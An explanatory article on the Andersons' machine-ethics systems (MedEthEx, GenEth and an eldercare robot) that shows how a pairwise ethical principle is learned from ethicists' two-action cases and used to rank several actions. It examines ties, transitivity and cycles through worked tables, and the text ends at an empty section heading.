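# Ranking three or more actions with a learned pairwise ethical preference principle

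## The idea of ranking actions by comparing them two at a time

Machine ethics is a field of AI research that aims to make machines behave in ethically acceptable ways. One of its longest-running projects belongs to Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut. With collaborators, they have built systems that learn a rule, which they call a principle, for comparing any two actions. The systems learn it from cases with two options where ethicists have said which option is better. Most machines can do more than two things at any moment, so the Andersons use the principle in a sorting routine, like those that alphabetize names, and the machine performs the action ranked first.

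Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, describe the procedure for a robot that assists an elderly person. The robot can take six actions: charge its battery, remind the patient to take a medication, engage a patient who has been still for too long, warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or return to a position where it waits for tasks ("seek task"). The software uses sensor data and stored information to give each action a list of seven whole numbers, one for each duty. A positive number means that the action satisfies the duty, and a negative number means that it violates the duty. The principle, written p(a, b), takes the lists for two actions and returns true if, by its criteria, action a is ethically preferable to action b. Because the principle can compare only two actions at a time,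 the sorting routine applies it to one pair after another and uses the results to rank all six.

Liao and colleagues work through a situation in which the robot has a full battery and has already reminded the patient, who has refused the medication. The resulting ranking is warn, notify, seek task, charge, engage, remind, so the robot issues the warning. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017) show the same six actions with different duty values in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, where remind ranks first.

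### Why start from pairs

The preference for pairs comes from the moral theory behind the systems. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) imagines that he has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, but could help the victims of an accident if he broke the promise. He thinks he should break it. A utilitarian would say this is because helping produces more good. Ross says he has two duties, to keep promises and to relieve distress, and that in these circumstances the duty to relieve distress is "more of a duty". To separate the two explanations, he supposes that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while another act would produce 1,001 units for someone to whom he has promised nothing. If only the total mattered, he ought to break the promise for one extra unit. Ross thinks only a much larger difference would justify breaking it.

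He calls such duties prima facie duties, meaning that each is binding unless a weightier duty overrides it. If an act keeps a promise and nothing else of moral significance bears on it, the act is one's actual duty. Ross's provisional list has seven headings: fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others. Skelton (2024), in *Hierarchy and Heterarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good*, counts five basic duties, because Ross later brings justice and self-improvement under the general duty to produce good.

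Ross gives no formula for resolving conflicts between duties. Some duties tend to outweigh others. For instance, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) explains that it takes a substantial benefit to justify harming someone. But no duty always outweighs the others, and Skelton regards this lack of a fixed hierarchy as one of the theory's attractions. Ross compares judging an act to judging a poem, whose merit nobody deduces from a list of its beauties and defects. He answers the complaint that this leaves people without a principle for deciding by arguing that his utilitarian rivals must also rely on opinion when they weigh knowledge against pleasure.

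That reply may satisfy a philosopher, but a programmer needs a procedure that a computer can run. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, also object that if intuition settles every conflict, people can rationalise whatever they feel like doing. They propose collecting cases on which ethicists agree, having a learning program abstract a principle from them, and testing the principle on further cases. In one of their cases, a patient's long-standing religious beliefs lead him to refuse an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. They hold that the doctor should accept the refusal rather than try again to change his mind, because the decision is fully the patient's own. A person can choose between these two actions without a general theory of how to weigh autonomy against harm.

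Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, write that defenders of prima facie duties find it intuitively obvious in particular cases which duty should prevail. Ross was more guarded, and thought that a judgement about one's actual duty is a considered opinion and never certain. The Andersons put 28 questions from four domains to five ethicists, and 123 of the 140 answers matched those of their system. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who matched on all 28, and 60% of the questions came from cases used in training. The other four matched on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%, and there was no question on which a majority of the five disagreed with the system. For a small panel, this is decent evidence that ethicists agree about pairs of actions, but it is no evidence about rankings of three or more, because each dilemma had two options.

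Using pairs can also reduce the number of judgments needed. Six actions form 15 pairs but 42 sets of three or more, and each action's duty values can change from one situation to the next, so asking ethicists to judge every set in every situation is impractical. A rule for pairs seems to cover every set, provided that its verdicts are consistent with one another.

### From Jeremy to the eldercare robot

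The project's website, Machine Ethics, dates its first program, Jeremy, to 2004. Jeremy implemented a simple utilitarianism. For each person affected by an action, it multiplied an estimate of pleasure (from 2 down to −2) by a likelihood (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2), then added up the products. This gave every action a single score, so Jeremy could rank actions without comparing them in pairs. The Andersons gave up the theory because it can permit killing one person to save several, and they lost this way of ranking actions along with it.

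MedEthEx (2005–06), their first system with a learned principle, gave advice only on the kind of dilemma in the antibiotic case. The 2006 article describes a procedure that looks for an action that supersedes all the others, but this dilemma offered only two actions, "try again" and "accept", so there was nothing to rank. In 2010 the Andersons reported a prototype that ran on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and used an ethical principle to choose its actions.

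GenEth (2013–14) generalised the learning method so that an ethicist, in dialogue with the program, could develop a principle for any domain. Each dilemma still had two actions. *GENETH*, an early account by Anderson and Anderson, leaves dilemmas with more actions to future research but proposes that a machine could use the learned principle to sort its options. The eldercare robot (2015–19), developed with Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, put this proposal into practice. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) presents a virtual and a physical version.

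### Ties, missing verdicts and cycles

Whether pairwise verdicts produce a ranking depends on a few standard properties of binary relations. A binary relation, such as "is taller than" or "is an ancestor of", either holds or does not hold between two items taken in order. The principle is a binary relation on actions. It can return true or false in each direction, so any two actions a and b have four possible outcomes.

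| p(a, b) | p(b, a) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| true | false | a is strictly preferred to b |
| false | true | b is strictly preferred to a |
| true | true | tie |
| false | false | no verdict |

The last two rows are easy to confuse, and the Andersons' papers use both for actions that are equally good. GenEth begins with a principle that returns true for every pair, which makes every pair a tie, and the Andersons describe this as all actions being equally preferable. But in the simplest worked example in *GENETH*, the finished principle returns true only if the first action scores at least one point higher on a single duty. Two actions with the same score therefore get false in both directions, which is no verdict. A missing verdict can mean that the actions are equal, or just that the principle doesn't cover them.

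A relation is total if every pair gets a strict preference or a tie. "At least as tall as" is total, but "is an ancestor of" is not, since neither of two sisters is the other's ancestor.

A relation is transitive if, whenever p(a, b) and p(b, c) are true, p(a, c) is also true. "Is an ancestor of" and "at least as tall as" are both transitive. "Beats" in the game of rock, paper, scissors is not, because rock beats scissors and scissors beat paper, but paper beats rock. A chain of strict preferences that returns to its starting point like this is called a cycle. A transitive relation cannot contain a cycle, but a relation can fail to be transitive without containing one. For example, suppose that warn is strictly preferred to notify and notify to charge, but neither warn nor charge is preferred to the other. There is no cycle, but the relation is not transitive because p(warn, charge) is not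 true.

An action is unbeaten if no available alternative is strictly preferred to it. In the example with the missing link, only warn is unbeaten. A three-way cycle leaves no unbeaten action, while three actions with no verdicts between them are all unbeaten.

If a relation is both total and transitive, it puts any finite set of actions into ranked groups of equals. The argument is short:

1. Ties carry over. If a ties with b and b with c, then p(a, b) and p(b, c) give p(a, c), and the same step backwards gives p(c, a). So a ties with c. Counting each action as tied with itself, every action falls into exactly one group of mutual ties.
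2. Preferences hold between whole groups. Say a is strictly preferred to b, a′ ties with a, and b′ ties with b. Then p(a′, a), p(a, b) and p(b, b′) give p(a′, b′). If p(b′, a′) were also true, the chain from b through b′ and a′ to a would make p(b, a) true, and it is false. So a′ is strictly preferred to b′.
3. One group is on top. Start from any group and move to a group that is strictly preferred to it, for as long as there is one. Transitivity rules out coming back to an earlier group, and the set is finite, so the climb stops. Because the relation is total, the group where it stops is strictly preferred to all the rest. Set that group aside and repeat.

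The first step needs transitivity for ties as well as for strict preferences. For example, if actions a, b and c score 2, 1 and 0 on a single duty, and the principle returns true whenever the first action's score minus the second's is at least −1, then a ties with b and b ties with c, but a is strictly preferred to c. The principle gives an answer for every pair and creates no cycle of strict preferences. But the actions can't be divided into groups of equals, because b would have to be in the same group as both a and c, while a and c would have to be in different groups.

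### Sorting three actions by hand

A comparison sort orders a list using only the results of a comparison function, which tests two items at a time. Insertion sort is one of the simplest. It takes the items one at a time and places each among those already sorted, starting from the back and moving the new item forward as long as the comparison function ranks it ahead of the item in front of it.

Suppose the robot's sorting routine receives three actions in the order warn, notify, charge. It starts the list with warn. For notify, it calls p(notify, warn), gets false, and leaves notify second. For charge, it calls p(charge, notify), gets false again, and leaves charge third. The routine finishes after two calls without comparing charge with warn.

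If the same actions are given in the order charge, notify, warn, the sort first calls p(notify, charge), which returns true, so notify moves ahead of charge. Then p(warn, charge) and p(warn, notify) both return true, so warn moves to the front. The final list is the same as before, but the sort took three calls and compared every pair. The comparisons a sort makes depend on the sorting routine and the initial order of the items.

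Sorting is fast because it skips pairs. The best methods can order six items with at most ten of the fifteen comparisons. A hundred items form 4,950 pairs, and merge sort, a common method, never compares more than 573 of them. Sorting methods infer the order of the remaining pairs by transitivity, so if warn goes before notify and notify before charge, the routine puts warn before charge without testing that pair. This inference is safe for names or heights, but with a learned principle the skipped comparison might have gone the other way, and the finished list would not show it.

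The Andersons' papers differ on transitivity. In 2006 Anderson and colleagues called it an open question whether the relationships between prima facie duties are transitive, and gave this as one reason for choosing a flexible learning method. *GENETH* states that the preference relation over actions is transitive and can therefore be used to sort them. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, write more cautiously that a principle "can be used to define" a transitive relation, and the 2015 paper repeats the phrase.

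Ross's theory does not settle whether these comparisons are transitive. Skelton reports that, for Ross, one's actual duty is the available act with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. If that balance were a number, like Jeremy's totals, the comparisons would be transitive, but Ross offers no scale for measuring it. The verdicts on different pairs can also rest on different duties. In the robot's case, warn ranks above notify because it intrudes less on the patient's autonomy, and notify ranks above charge because it does more to prevent harm. When the comparisons are moral verdicts of this kind, what justifies concluding from those two that warn ranks above charge?

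## How the preference principle is learned from two-action cases

MedEthEx and GenEth learn a principle from pairs of actions and check it only against pairs. The principle might therefore not be transitive, so it isn't safe to infer a third comparison from two others.

### Turning actions into numbers

In GenEth, an ethically relevant feature is something that counts for or against an action, such as harm or respect for a patient's autonomy. A whole number records how far the feature is present (positive) or absent (negative). Each feature has a duty either to maximise or to minimise it. An action's value on a duty is the feature's number, with the sign flipped if the duty is to minimise, so an action that involves one degree of harm scores −1 on the duty to minimise harm. An action's duty vector lists its values on all the duties and is the only information the learning program has about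 the action.

A case is a pair of actions plus an ethicist's verdict on which is preferable. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson give the example of a patient who refuses medication and a robot that can either notify an overseer or not. The robot has two duties, to minimise harm and to maximise respect for autonomy. Notifying has the vector (1, −1) on these duties, and not notifying has (−1, 1). Preventing harm matters more here, so notifying is preferable. The program subtracts the vector of the worse action from that of the better one and keeps the duty differentials, (2, −2), which mean that notifying does two degrees better on harm and two degrees worse on autonomy.

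A principle consists of one or more clauses, and each clause sets a lower bound on every duty differential. With m duties, the rule is:

p(a, b) is true if, for at least one clause j, Δd₁ ≥ v₁ⱼ and Δd₂ ≥ v₂ⱼ and … and Δdₘ ≥ vₘⱼ. Otherwise it is false.

Here Δdᵢ is a's value on duty i minus b's value, and vᵢⱼ is the lower bound that clause j sets for that duty. A bound at the lowest possible differential rules nothing out, so a clause written in words can omit it.

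The rule uses only the differences between the two actions' scores, so it gives the same verdict for 2 against 1 as for 0 against −1. If p(a, b) is true, it stays true when a does better on any duty. Anderson and colleagues had found a weighted sum of the duties too inflexible, so they preferred learned clauses.

### Learning from two driving cases

GenEth uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that looks for logical rules separating positive examples from negative ones. When an ethicist prefers a to b, the pair in that order is a positive case, for which p should return true. GenEth creates a negative case by swapping the actions, which reverses the sign of every differential, and p should return false for it. A rule "covers" a case if it returns true for it. The program needs a rule that covers every positive training case and no negative one:

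1. Start with a single clause that has every bound at its lowest possible value, so that it covers every pair.
2. Raise the bounds until the clause covers no negative case.
3. If a positive case is lost along the way, add another clause with the lowest bounds. Raise them until this clause covers no negative case but does cover at least one of the lost positive cases.
4. Keep adding clauses until every positive case has one that covers it.

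Anderson and Anderson demonstrate this with a system that can take control of a car from its driver. The first two cases involve three duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy.

In case 1, there is an object ahead, and the driver moves into a clear lane. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1) and leaving the driver in control scores (1, −1, 1). The ethicist prefers to leave the driver in control, so the positive case is (0, 0, 2) and the negative case is (0, 0, −2). Values run from −1 to 1, so differentials run from −2 to 2, and the starting clause is (−2, −2, −2). The bounds for collisions and lane can't separate the two cases, since both have 0 there. Raising the autonomy bound by one step, to −1, excludes the negative case and keeps the positive one. The principle is now (−2, −2, −1), which requires an autonomy differential of at least −1.

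A bound of 0, 1 or 2 would have separated the cases just as well. GenEth uses −1 because it searches for the most general rule that fits, and this choice affects pairs outside the training set. With a bound of −1, two actions with identical values tie, and so do two actions that differ by one degree of autonomy. In the one-duty *GENETH* example from the previous section, the bound is 1 because Anderson and Anderson also count pairs of equal actions as negative cases.

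In case 2, the driver has been going in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. The scores are (1, 1, −1) for taking control and (1, −1, 1) for leaving the driver in control, and the ethicist prefers taking control. The positive case is therefore (0, 2, −2) and the negative case is (0, −2, 2). The principle learned from case 1 misclassifies both, so GenEth starts again from (−2, −2, −2) with all four examples.

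No single clause can cover both positive cases and exclude both negative ones. To cover both positive cases, a clause needs bounds no higher than 0 for collisions, 0 for lane and −2 for autonomy, and any such clause also covers the negative case (0, 0, −2). GenEth therefore raises the lane and autonomy bounds to −1, which excludes both negative cases but no longer covers the positive case (0, 2, −2). It adds a second clause to cover that case and raises that clause's lane bound to 1. The resulting principle is ((−2, −1, −1), (−2, 1, −2)).

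| Differentials (collisions, lane, autonomy) | Lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1 | Lane ≥ 1 | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: (0, 0, 2) | yes | no | true |
| Case 1 swapped: (0, 0, −2) | no | no | false |
| Case 2: (0, 2, −2) | no | yes | true |
| Case 2 swapped: (0, −2, 2) | no | no | false |

### When two cases contradict each other

This procedure fails if the same differentials appear as both a positive and a negative case. The *GENETH* paper shows how the program handles this in a dialogue about medication reminders, where the choice is again whether to notify an overseer.

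In one case the medication would bring a small benefit, and the patient doesn't want to take it yet. The ethicist prefers not to notify. The user first enters only benefit as a feature, and not notifying does worse on it. GenEth doesn't accept a case in which the preferred action does no better than the other on any duty, so it prompts the user for another feature, and the user adds respect for autonomy. The positive case is then (0, −2, 2) for harm, benefit and autonomy, and the negative case is (0, 2, −2).

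In the next case, the medication would make debilitating symptoms vanish, and the ethicist prefers to notify. But on a scale from −1 to 1, this benefit gets the same value as the small benefit, so the new positive case is (0, 2, −2), which is already recorded as a negative case. GenEth prompts the user either to change a verdict or to find a difference between the cases. The user widens the benefit scale to between −2 and 2, which turns the new case into (0, 4, −2). A clause requiring benefit ≥ 3 can now separate the large benefit from the small one.

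In another case, the benefit is again small, but this time the patient doesn't respond at all, and the ethicist prefers to notify. The numbers are again (0, 2, −2). Widening a range wouldn't help because the benefit is no larger than before, so the user adds interaction as a feature, and GenEth infers a duty to maximise it. The case becomes (0, 2, −2, 2), and a new clause, interaction ≥ 1, covers it.

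Because the user can add duties during training, nobody has to list every relevant duty beforehand. But a user who can always add another duty can reconcile almost any two verdicts, even if one of them is mistaken. So the lack of contradictions at the end of training is only weak evidence that the verdicts are right.

### Ties in the finished driving principle

The driving example has four more cases. The ethicist would leave control with a driver who is speeding to take a passenger to a hospital. The ethicist would take control from a driver who is greatly exceeding the speed limit for no apparent reason, from one who is about to hit a person and hasn't braked, and from one who starts to brake for a bale of hay with another vehicle close behind. These cases add duties to keep within the speed limit and to prevent imminent harm to people. The program learns five clauses from the six cases:

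1. lane ≥ 1
2. collisions ≥ 1
3. harm ≥ 1
4. speed limit ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1
5. lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1 and speed limit ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −1

"Collisions" and "harm" stand for the duties to prevent them, so higher values are better.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car that can either stay in its lane and hit them or swerve across the line. Staying scores 1 on lane and −1 on harm, while swerving scores −1 on lane and 1 on harm. Clause 1 makes p(stay, swerve) true because the lane differential is 2, and clause 3 makes p(swerve, stay) true because the harm differential is 2. The principle therefore treats the two actions as tied. Their values on the other duties make no difference, and neither does the severity of the harm, because clause 1 has no condition about harm.

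None of the six cases involves a conflict between staying in lane and preventing harm, so training did not rule this out. Adding the pedestrian case, with swerving as the preferred action, would correct the problem. Clause 1 would then cover a negative case, so the program would have to restrict the clause, for instance by also requiring harm ≥ −1. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases cannot capture everything that matters in driving, and they expect further cases to refine the principle.

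Another tie is harder to defend, and it arises because clause 5 sets no bound on collisions. Suppose two actions differ only in how well they prevent a collision, and one is better by four degrees, the largest difference the scale allows. Clause 2 makes p true for the better action against the worse one, but clause 5 also makes p true in the other direction, so the principle ties them. GenEth would reject a case in which an ethicist entered the worse action as preferable, but it doesn't apply this check to the verdicts of the finished principle.

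*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes a GenEth principle as dividing the space of differentials into regions that each specify which action is preferable. With the driving principle, the regions for the two verdicts overlap, and every pair of actions whose differentials fall in the overlap is a tie.

The driving principle, however, is total in the sense defined in the previous section, because it holds in at least one direction for every pair of actions. If two actions differ on lane, collisions or harm, the better one satisfies clause 1, 2 or 3. If they are equal on all three but differ on the speed limit, the better one satisfies clause 4. If they are equal on that too, whichever respects autonomy at least as much satisfies clause 5.

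### The MedEthEx cases and clauses

MedEthEx learned its principle in a similar way, but its designers fixed the duties and their ranges in advance. In each case, a patient has refused a recommended treatment, and the healthcare worker can try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal. The three duties are nonmaleficence (avoiding and preventing harm), beneficence (improving the patient's quality of life) and respect for autonomy. Nonmaleficence and beneficence range from −2 to 2. For autonomy, trying again always scores −1, while accepting scores 2 if the patient's decision is fully autonomous and 1 if it isn't.

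Anderson and colleagues trained the system on four of the 18 cases they count as possible in this dilemma. Case 1 is the antibiotic refusal described in the previous section. In case 2, a patient refuses a drug that would only ease some symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours that it is unsafe. In case 3, a patient with incurable cancer has convinced himself that he is cancer-free and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months. In case 4, a patient refuses simple surgery to remove a large growth on his face that has damaged his career and social life. The doctor believes that depression explains the refusal.

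| Case | Try again | Accept | Preferable action | Differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Antibiotic | (2, 2, −1) | (−2, −2, 2) | accept | (−4, −4, 3) |
| 2. Virus symptoms | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | accept | (0, −2, 2) |
| 3. Chemotherapy | (1, 1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) | try again | (2, 2, −2) |
| 4. Facial growth | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | try again | (0, 4, −2) |

The values are in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy. From these cases and their swapped versions, MedEthEx learned four clauses:

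1. autonomy ≥ 3
2. nonmaleficence ≥ −1 and beneficence ≥ −3 and autonomy ≥ −1
3. nonmaleficence ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ −2
4. beneficence ≥ 3 and autonomy ≥ −2

Each clause covers the training case with the same number, and the bounds fall where they do because of the negative cases. For example, the negative case made by swapping case 2 is (0, 2, −2), and case 4 is (0, 4, −2). They differ only on beneficence, and the bound of 3 in clause 4 lies between their values of 2 and 4.

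Anderson and colleagues conclude that a healthcare worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would involve any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. They take this as support for Ross's view that harm weighs more than lost benefit. A lead of 1 on nonmaleficence is enough in clause 3, but clause 4 requires a lead of 3 on beneficence.

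Clause 2 covers far more than the case it came from. It even covers the differentials (−1, −3, −1), where the first action is worse on all three duties. Anderson and colleagues call this kind of extension "somewhat speculative", but justify it because the space contains no negative case so far. If one turns up, the program can narrow the clause. The differentials (−1, −3, −1) can't occur in the original dilemma, because trying again and accepting always differ by at least two degrees on autonomy, but they could occur if a machine used the same clauses to compare other actions.

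### What training guarantees

When training succeeds, the principle agrees with the ethicist on every training pair. It returns true when the preferred action is compared with the other and false when the order is reversed, so each training pair gets a strict preference. Verdicts on all other pairs are extrapolations, which the Andersons call provisional.

Training never checks whether the verdicts on three actions fit together. Suppose that there are three duties, and that actions a, b and c have the vectors (1, 1, −2), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, 0, 0). An ethicist considers them in pairs and prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. The three positive cases are:

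- a over b: (2, −1, −1)
- b over c: (−1, 2, −1)
- c over a: (−1, −1, 2)

No two of these cases contradict each other, and in each one the preferred action does better on some duty, so they pass GenEth's checks. A single clause that requires every differential to be at least −1 covers all three cases. It covers none of the swapped cases, because each of those contains a −2. This principle meets GenEth's standards, but it contains a cycle, as would any other principle that fitted these cases. GenEth could detect the cycle only by comparing all three verdicts, and it has no step that does this.

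Even if an ethicist never gives such verdicts, a cycle could still arise among actions that nobody compared during training, because the clauses apply to every pair of actions that the duty values can describe.

### The Ethical Turing Test

The Andersons compared GenEth with five ethicists in what they call an Ethical Turing Test, and 123 of the ethicists' 140 answers (88%) matched the system's. The test adapts Alan Turing's proposal for judging whether a machine is intelligent. An ethicist and the system face the same dilemmas, and the system passes if enough of its choices match the ethicist's. The 28 questions covered medication reminders, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Anderson and Anderson report that the four ethicists from outside the project disagreed with the system on three, three, four and seven questions. All five ethicists agreed with it on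 17 of the 28. Disagreement was most common on reconsidering treatment, the dilemma that MedEthEx had addressed.

Training forces the principle to reproduce the verdicts on its training cases, so the 60% of questions drawn from those cases can only measure whether other ethicists share the verdicts. The remaining 11 questions test whether the principle extends correctly to new cases. One of them concerns a driver mildly exceeding the speed limit, whereas in the training case the driver greatly exceeds it.

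Every question offered only two actions, such as taking control or not, so the test never required the system to choose the best of three. It also didn't cover comparisons across different kinds of decision, such as whether a robot should charge its battery or remind a patient to take a medication.

Good agreement on pairs may not be enough to rank several actions reliably. Suppose that each of the principle's verdicts has an 88% chance of matching an ethicist's, independently of the others. Then all 15 verdicts on the eldercare robot's six actions would match only about one time in seven. The robot performs only the top action, so mistakes further down the ranking do no harm, but even the five comparisons between the best action and its rivals would all match only about half the time. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and many comparisons will be easy, so the true figures, which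 the test doesn't provide, could be much better.

This problem extends beyond the Andersons' work. Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan find in *Benchmarking Machine Ethics* that the field has no agreed standards for evaluating ethical competence, and that existing benchmarks rarely specify whether they measure moral judgement, the assessment of options or the choice of an action. A more direct test for a robot that sorts its actions would be to give ethicists all the available actions at once, ask which one the robot should perform, and compare their answers with the action the robot ranks first.

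## How a robot sorts its possible actions with the principle

The eldercare robot always has six actions to choose from, so it uses its pairwise principle to rank more than two actions, which was not tested during training. Liao and colleagues print the duty values, the principle's clauses and the resulting order for one situation, so a reader can repeat the whole choice by hand.

### From sensor readings to an action

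The robot goes through the same steps each time it decides what to do:

1. It reduces its sensor readings and stored information to ten perceptions, each of which is true or false.
2. A decision tree turns the perceptions into a duty vector for each action.
3. A sorting routine orders the six actions, calling the principle for each comparison.
4. The robot performs the first action in the list.

The software can run this loop about ten times a second, so the ranking changes soon after the perceptions do.

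Two of the perceptions record whether the battery is low and whether it is fully charged. Three concern medication: whether a reminder is due, whether the robot has given it, and whether the patient has refused. The other five record whether the patient has been still for too long or isn't responding, whether the robot has already tried to engage or warn the patient, and whether the patient ignored the warning. The robot has to track its own past actions because, for example, it should notify an overseer only after a warning has failed.

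The original loop treats every perception as a fact, even when two conflict. Liao and colleagues consider a robot whose sensors report both a low battery and a full one. They add an eleventh perception, "battery abnormal", and a few rules for resolving the conflict. If the battery is abnormal, the robot rejects "fully charged" and keeps "low battery".

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. Here the questions are about the robot's perceptions, and each path ends in a set of duty values. The software derives the tree from examples that the project's ethicist supplied, so ethical judgement shapes both the tree and the principle's clauses. Even if the principle matched ethicists on every pair, the robot could still pick the wrong action if the tree produced the wrong duty values.

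### The duty values and the ten clauses

In the published situation, the patient has refused medication after a reminder, and the robot's battery is full. The seven duties are to honour commitments, maintain readiness, minimise harm to the patient, maximise good to the patient, minimise non-interaction, respect autonomy and prevent persistent immobility. The tables below shorten these names. A value of 1 means an action somewhat satisfies a duty, and 2 means it strongly satisfies it. Values of −1 and −2 mean it somewhat or strongly violates the duty, so a higher value is always better.

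| Duty | Charge | Remind | Engage | Warn | Notify | Seek task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readiness | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Harm | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Good | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Mobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The principle has ten clauses. In the next table, a dash marks a bound of −4, which sets no limit.

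| Clause | Commitments | Readiness | Harm | Good | Interaction | Autonomy | Mobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | – | – | −2 | – | – | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | – | – | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | – | 1 | −2 | – | – | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | −3 | 0 | −2 | – | – | 0 |
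| 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −1 | – | 1 | −1 | – | – | −1 |

Every clause except clause 5 requires the first action to do better than the second on one particular duty and limits how much worse it can do on others. For example, clause 7 requires the first action to be at least one degree better on harm, and allows it to be up to one degree worse on commitments and two degrees worse on good, but no worse on mobility. Clause 5 only requires the first action to be no worse on six duties and at most one degree worse on readiness.

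Clause 7 sets no limit on how much worse the preferred action can be for autonomy. In the MedEthEx antibiotic case, trying again is four degrees better than accepting the refusal on both harm and good, but three degrees worse on autonomy. MedEthEx's principle requires accepting the refusal, but those differentials would satisfy clause 7, so the eldercare principle would require trying again. The two principles were meant for different decisions, and their scales may not be interchangeable. Still, reusing the eldercare clauses for a patient whose refusal is fully autonomous would be risky.

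### Checking all fifteen pairs

The published order is warn, notify, seek task, charge, engage, remind. Each action in it has to beat the next one:

- **Warn over notify.** The two actions differ only on autonomy, where warn is one degree better. This meets clause 5, the one that Liao and colleagues cite, and also clause 3, which requires exactly this lead.
- **Notify over seek task.** Notify is two degrees better on harm, which meets clause 7. It is two degrees worse on good, the most that clause 7 allows.
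- **Seek task over charge.** Seek task is two degrees better on good and two degrees worse on readiness, which meets clause 4.
- **Charge over engage.** Charge is two degrees better on readiness and equal on everything else, which meets clause 5. Liao and colleagues also credit clause 8, but this is a mistake. Clause 8 requires a lead of at least 1 on commitments, and both actions score 0 there.
- **Engage over remind.** Engage is one degree better on commitments and equal on everything else, which meets clauses 5 and 8.

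These five comparisons don't guarantee the results of the other ten, so the next table gives all fifteen. It lists the duty differentials in the same order as before.

| Pair | Differentials | Clauses met |
|---|---|---|
| Warn over notify | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | 3, 5 |
| Warn over seek task | (0, 1, 2, −2, 0, −1, 0) | 7 |
| Warn over charge | (0, −1, 2, 0, 0, −1, 0) | 7, 10 |
| Warn over engage | (0, 1, 2, 0, 0, −1, 0) | 7, 10 |
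| Warn over remind | (1, 1, 2, 0, 0, −1, 0) | 7, 8, 10 |
| Notify over seek task | (0, 1, 2, −2, 0, −2, 0) | 7 |
| Notify over charge | (0, −1, 2, 0, 0, −2, 0) | 7, 10 |
| Notify over engage | (0, 1, 2, 0, 0, −2, 0) | 7, 10 |
| Notify over remind | (1, 1, 2, 0, 0, −2, 0) | 7, 8, 10 |
| Seek task over charge | (0, −2, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 |
| Seek task over engage | (0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0) | 4, 5 |
| Seek task over remind | (1, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0) | 4, 5, 8 |
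| Charge over engage | (0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 5 |
| Charge over remind | (1, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 5, 8 |
| Engage over remind | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 5, 8 |

The principle also returns false for all fifteen pairs in reverse. In eight of them, seek task, charge, engage or remind comes first and is two degrees worse on harm than warn or notify. Only clauses 1 and 2 allow a gap that large, and both require a lead on mobility, where every action scores 0. In six others, the first action leads on no duty, so only clause 5 could apply, and none of the six pairs meets it. In the last pair, charge comes first and leads seek task by 2 on readiness, but clause 9 requires a lead of 3.

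All fifteen preferences are therefore strict and agree with the published order. Any correct sorting routine will produce this list from any starting order. Clauses 4, 5 and 7 alone are enough to produce it. However, the same ten clauses can produce a cycle with other duty vectors.

Suppose the robot uses the insertion sort described earlier and receives the actions in the order of the first table's columns. It makes 14 comparisons and skips only the one between warn and seek task. It places seek task below notify, which is already below warn, and so infers that warn beats seek task. The table shows that this inference is correct.

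### Two other situations

The positions of charge and seek task depend on one degree of readiness. When Liao and colleagues resolve the battery conflict in favour of "low battery", charge rises from 1 to 2 on readiness, remind and engage fall from −1 to −2, and no other values change. Charge then meets clause 9 against seek task because it leads by three degrees on readiness and trails by two on good. Seek task still meets clause 4 against charge, so the two actions tie.

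Liao and colleagues write that the preferences in this situation are the same as before, but they overlook the tie between charge and seek task. The mistake doesn't affect the robot's choice, because warn and notify still beat both. But if charge and seek task were the top two actions, the principle would give a robot with a low battery no reason to charge it.

The duty values that Anderson and colleagues presented in 2017 produce a very different order. Remind scores 1 on commitments and every other action scores −1, while all six actions score 0 on harm. With these values, the ten clauses rank the actions in the order remind, seek task, charge, engage, warn, notify, and all fifteen preferences are again strict. Remind beats each of the others through clause 8. Warn and notify drop to the bottom because they no longer prevent more harm than the other actions but still intrude on the patient's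 autonomy.

### Using clauses and cases as explanations

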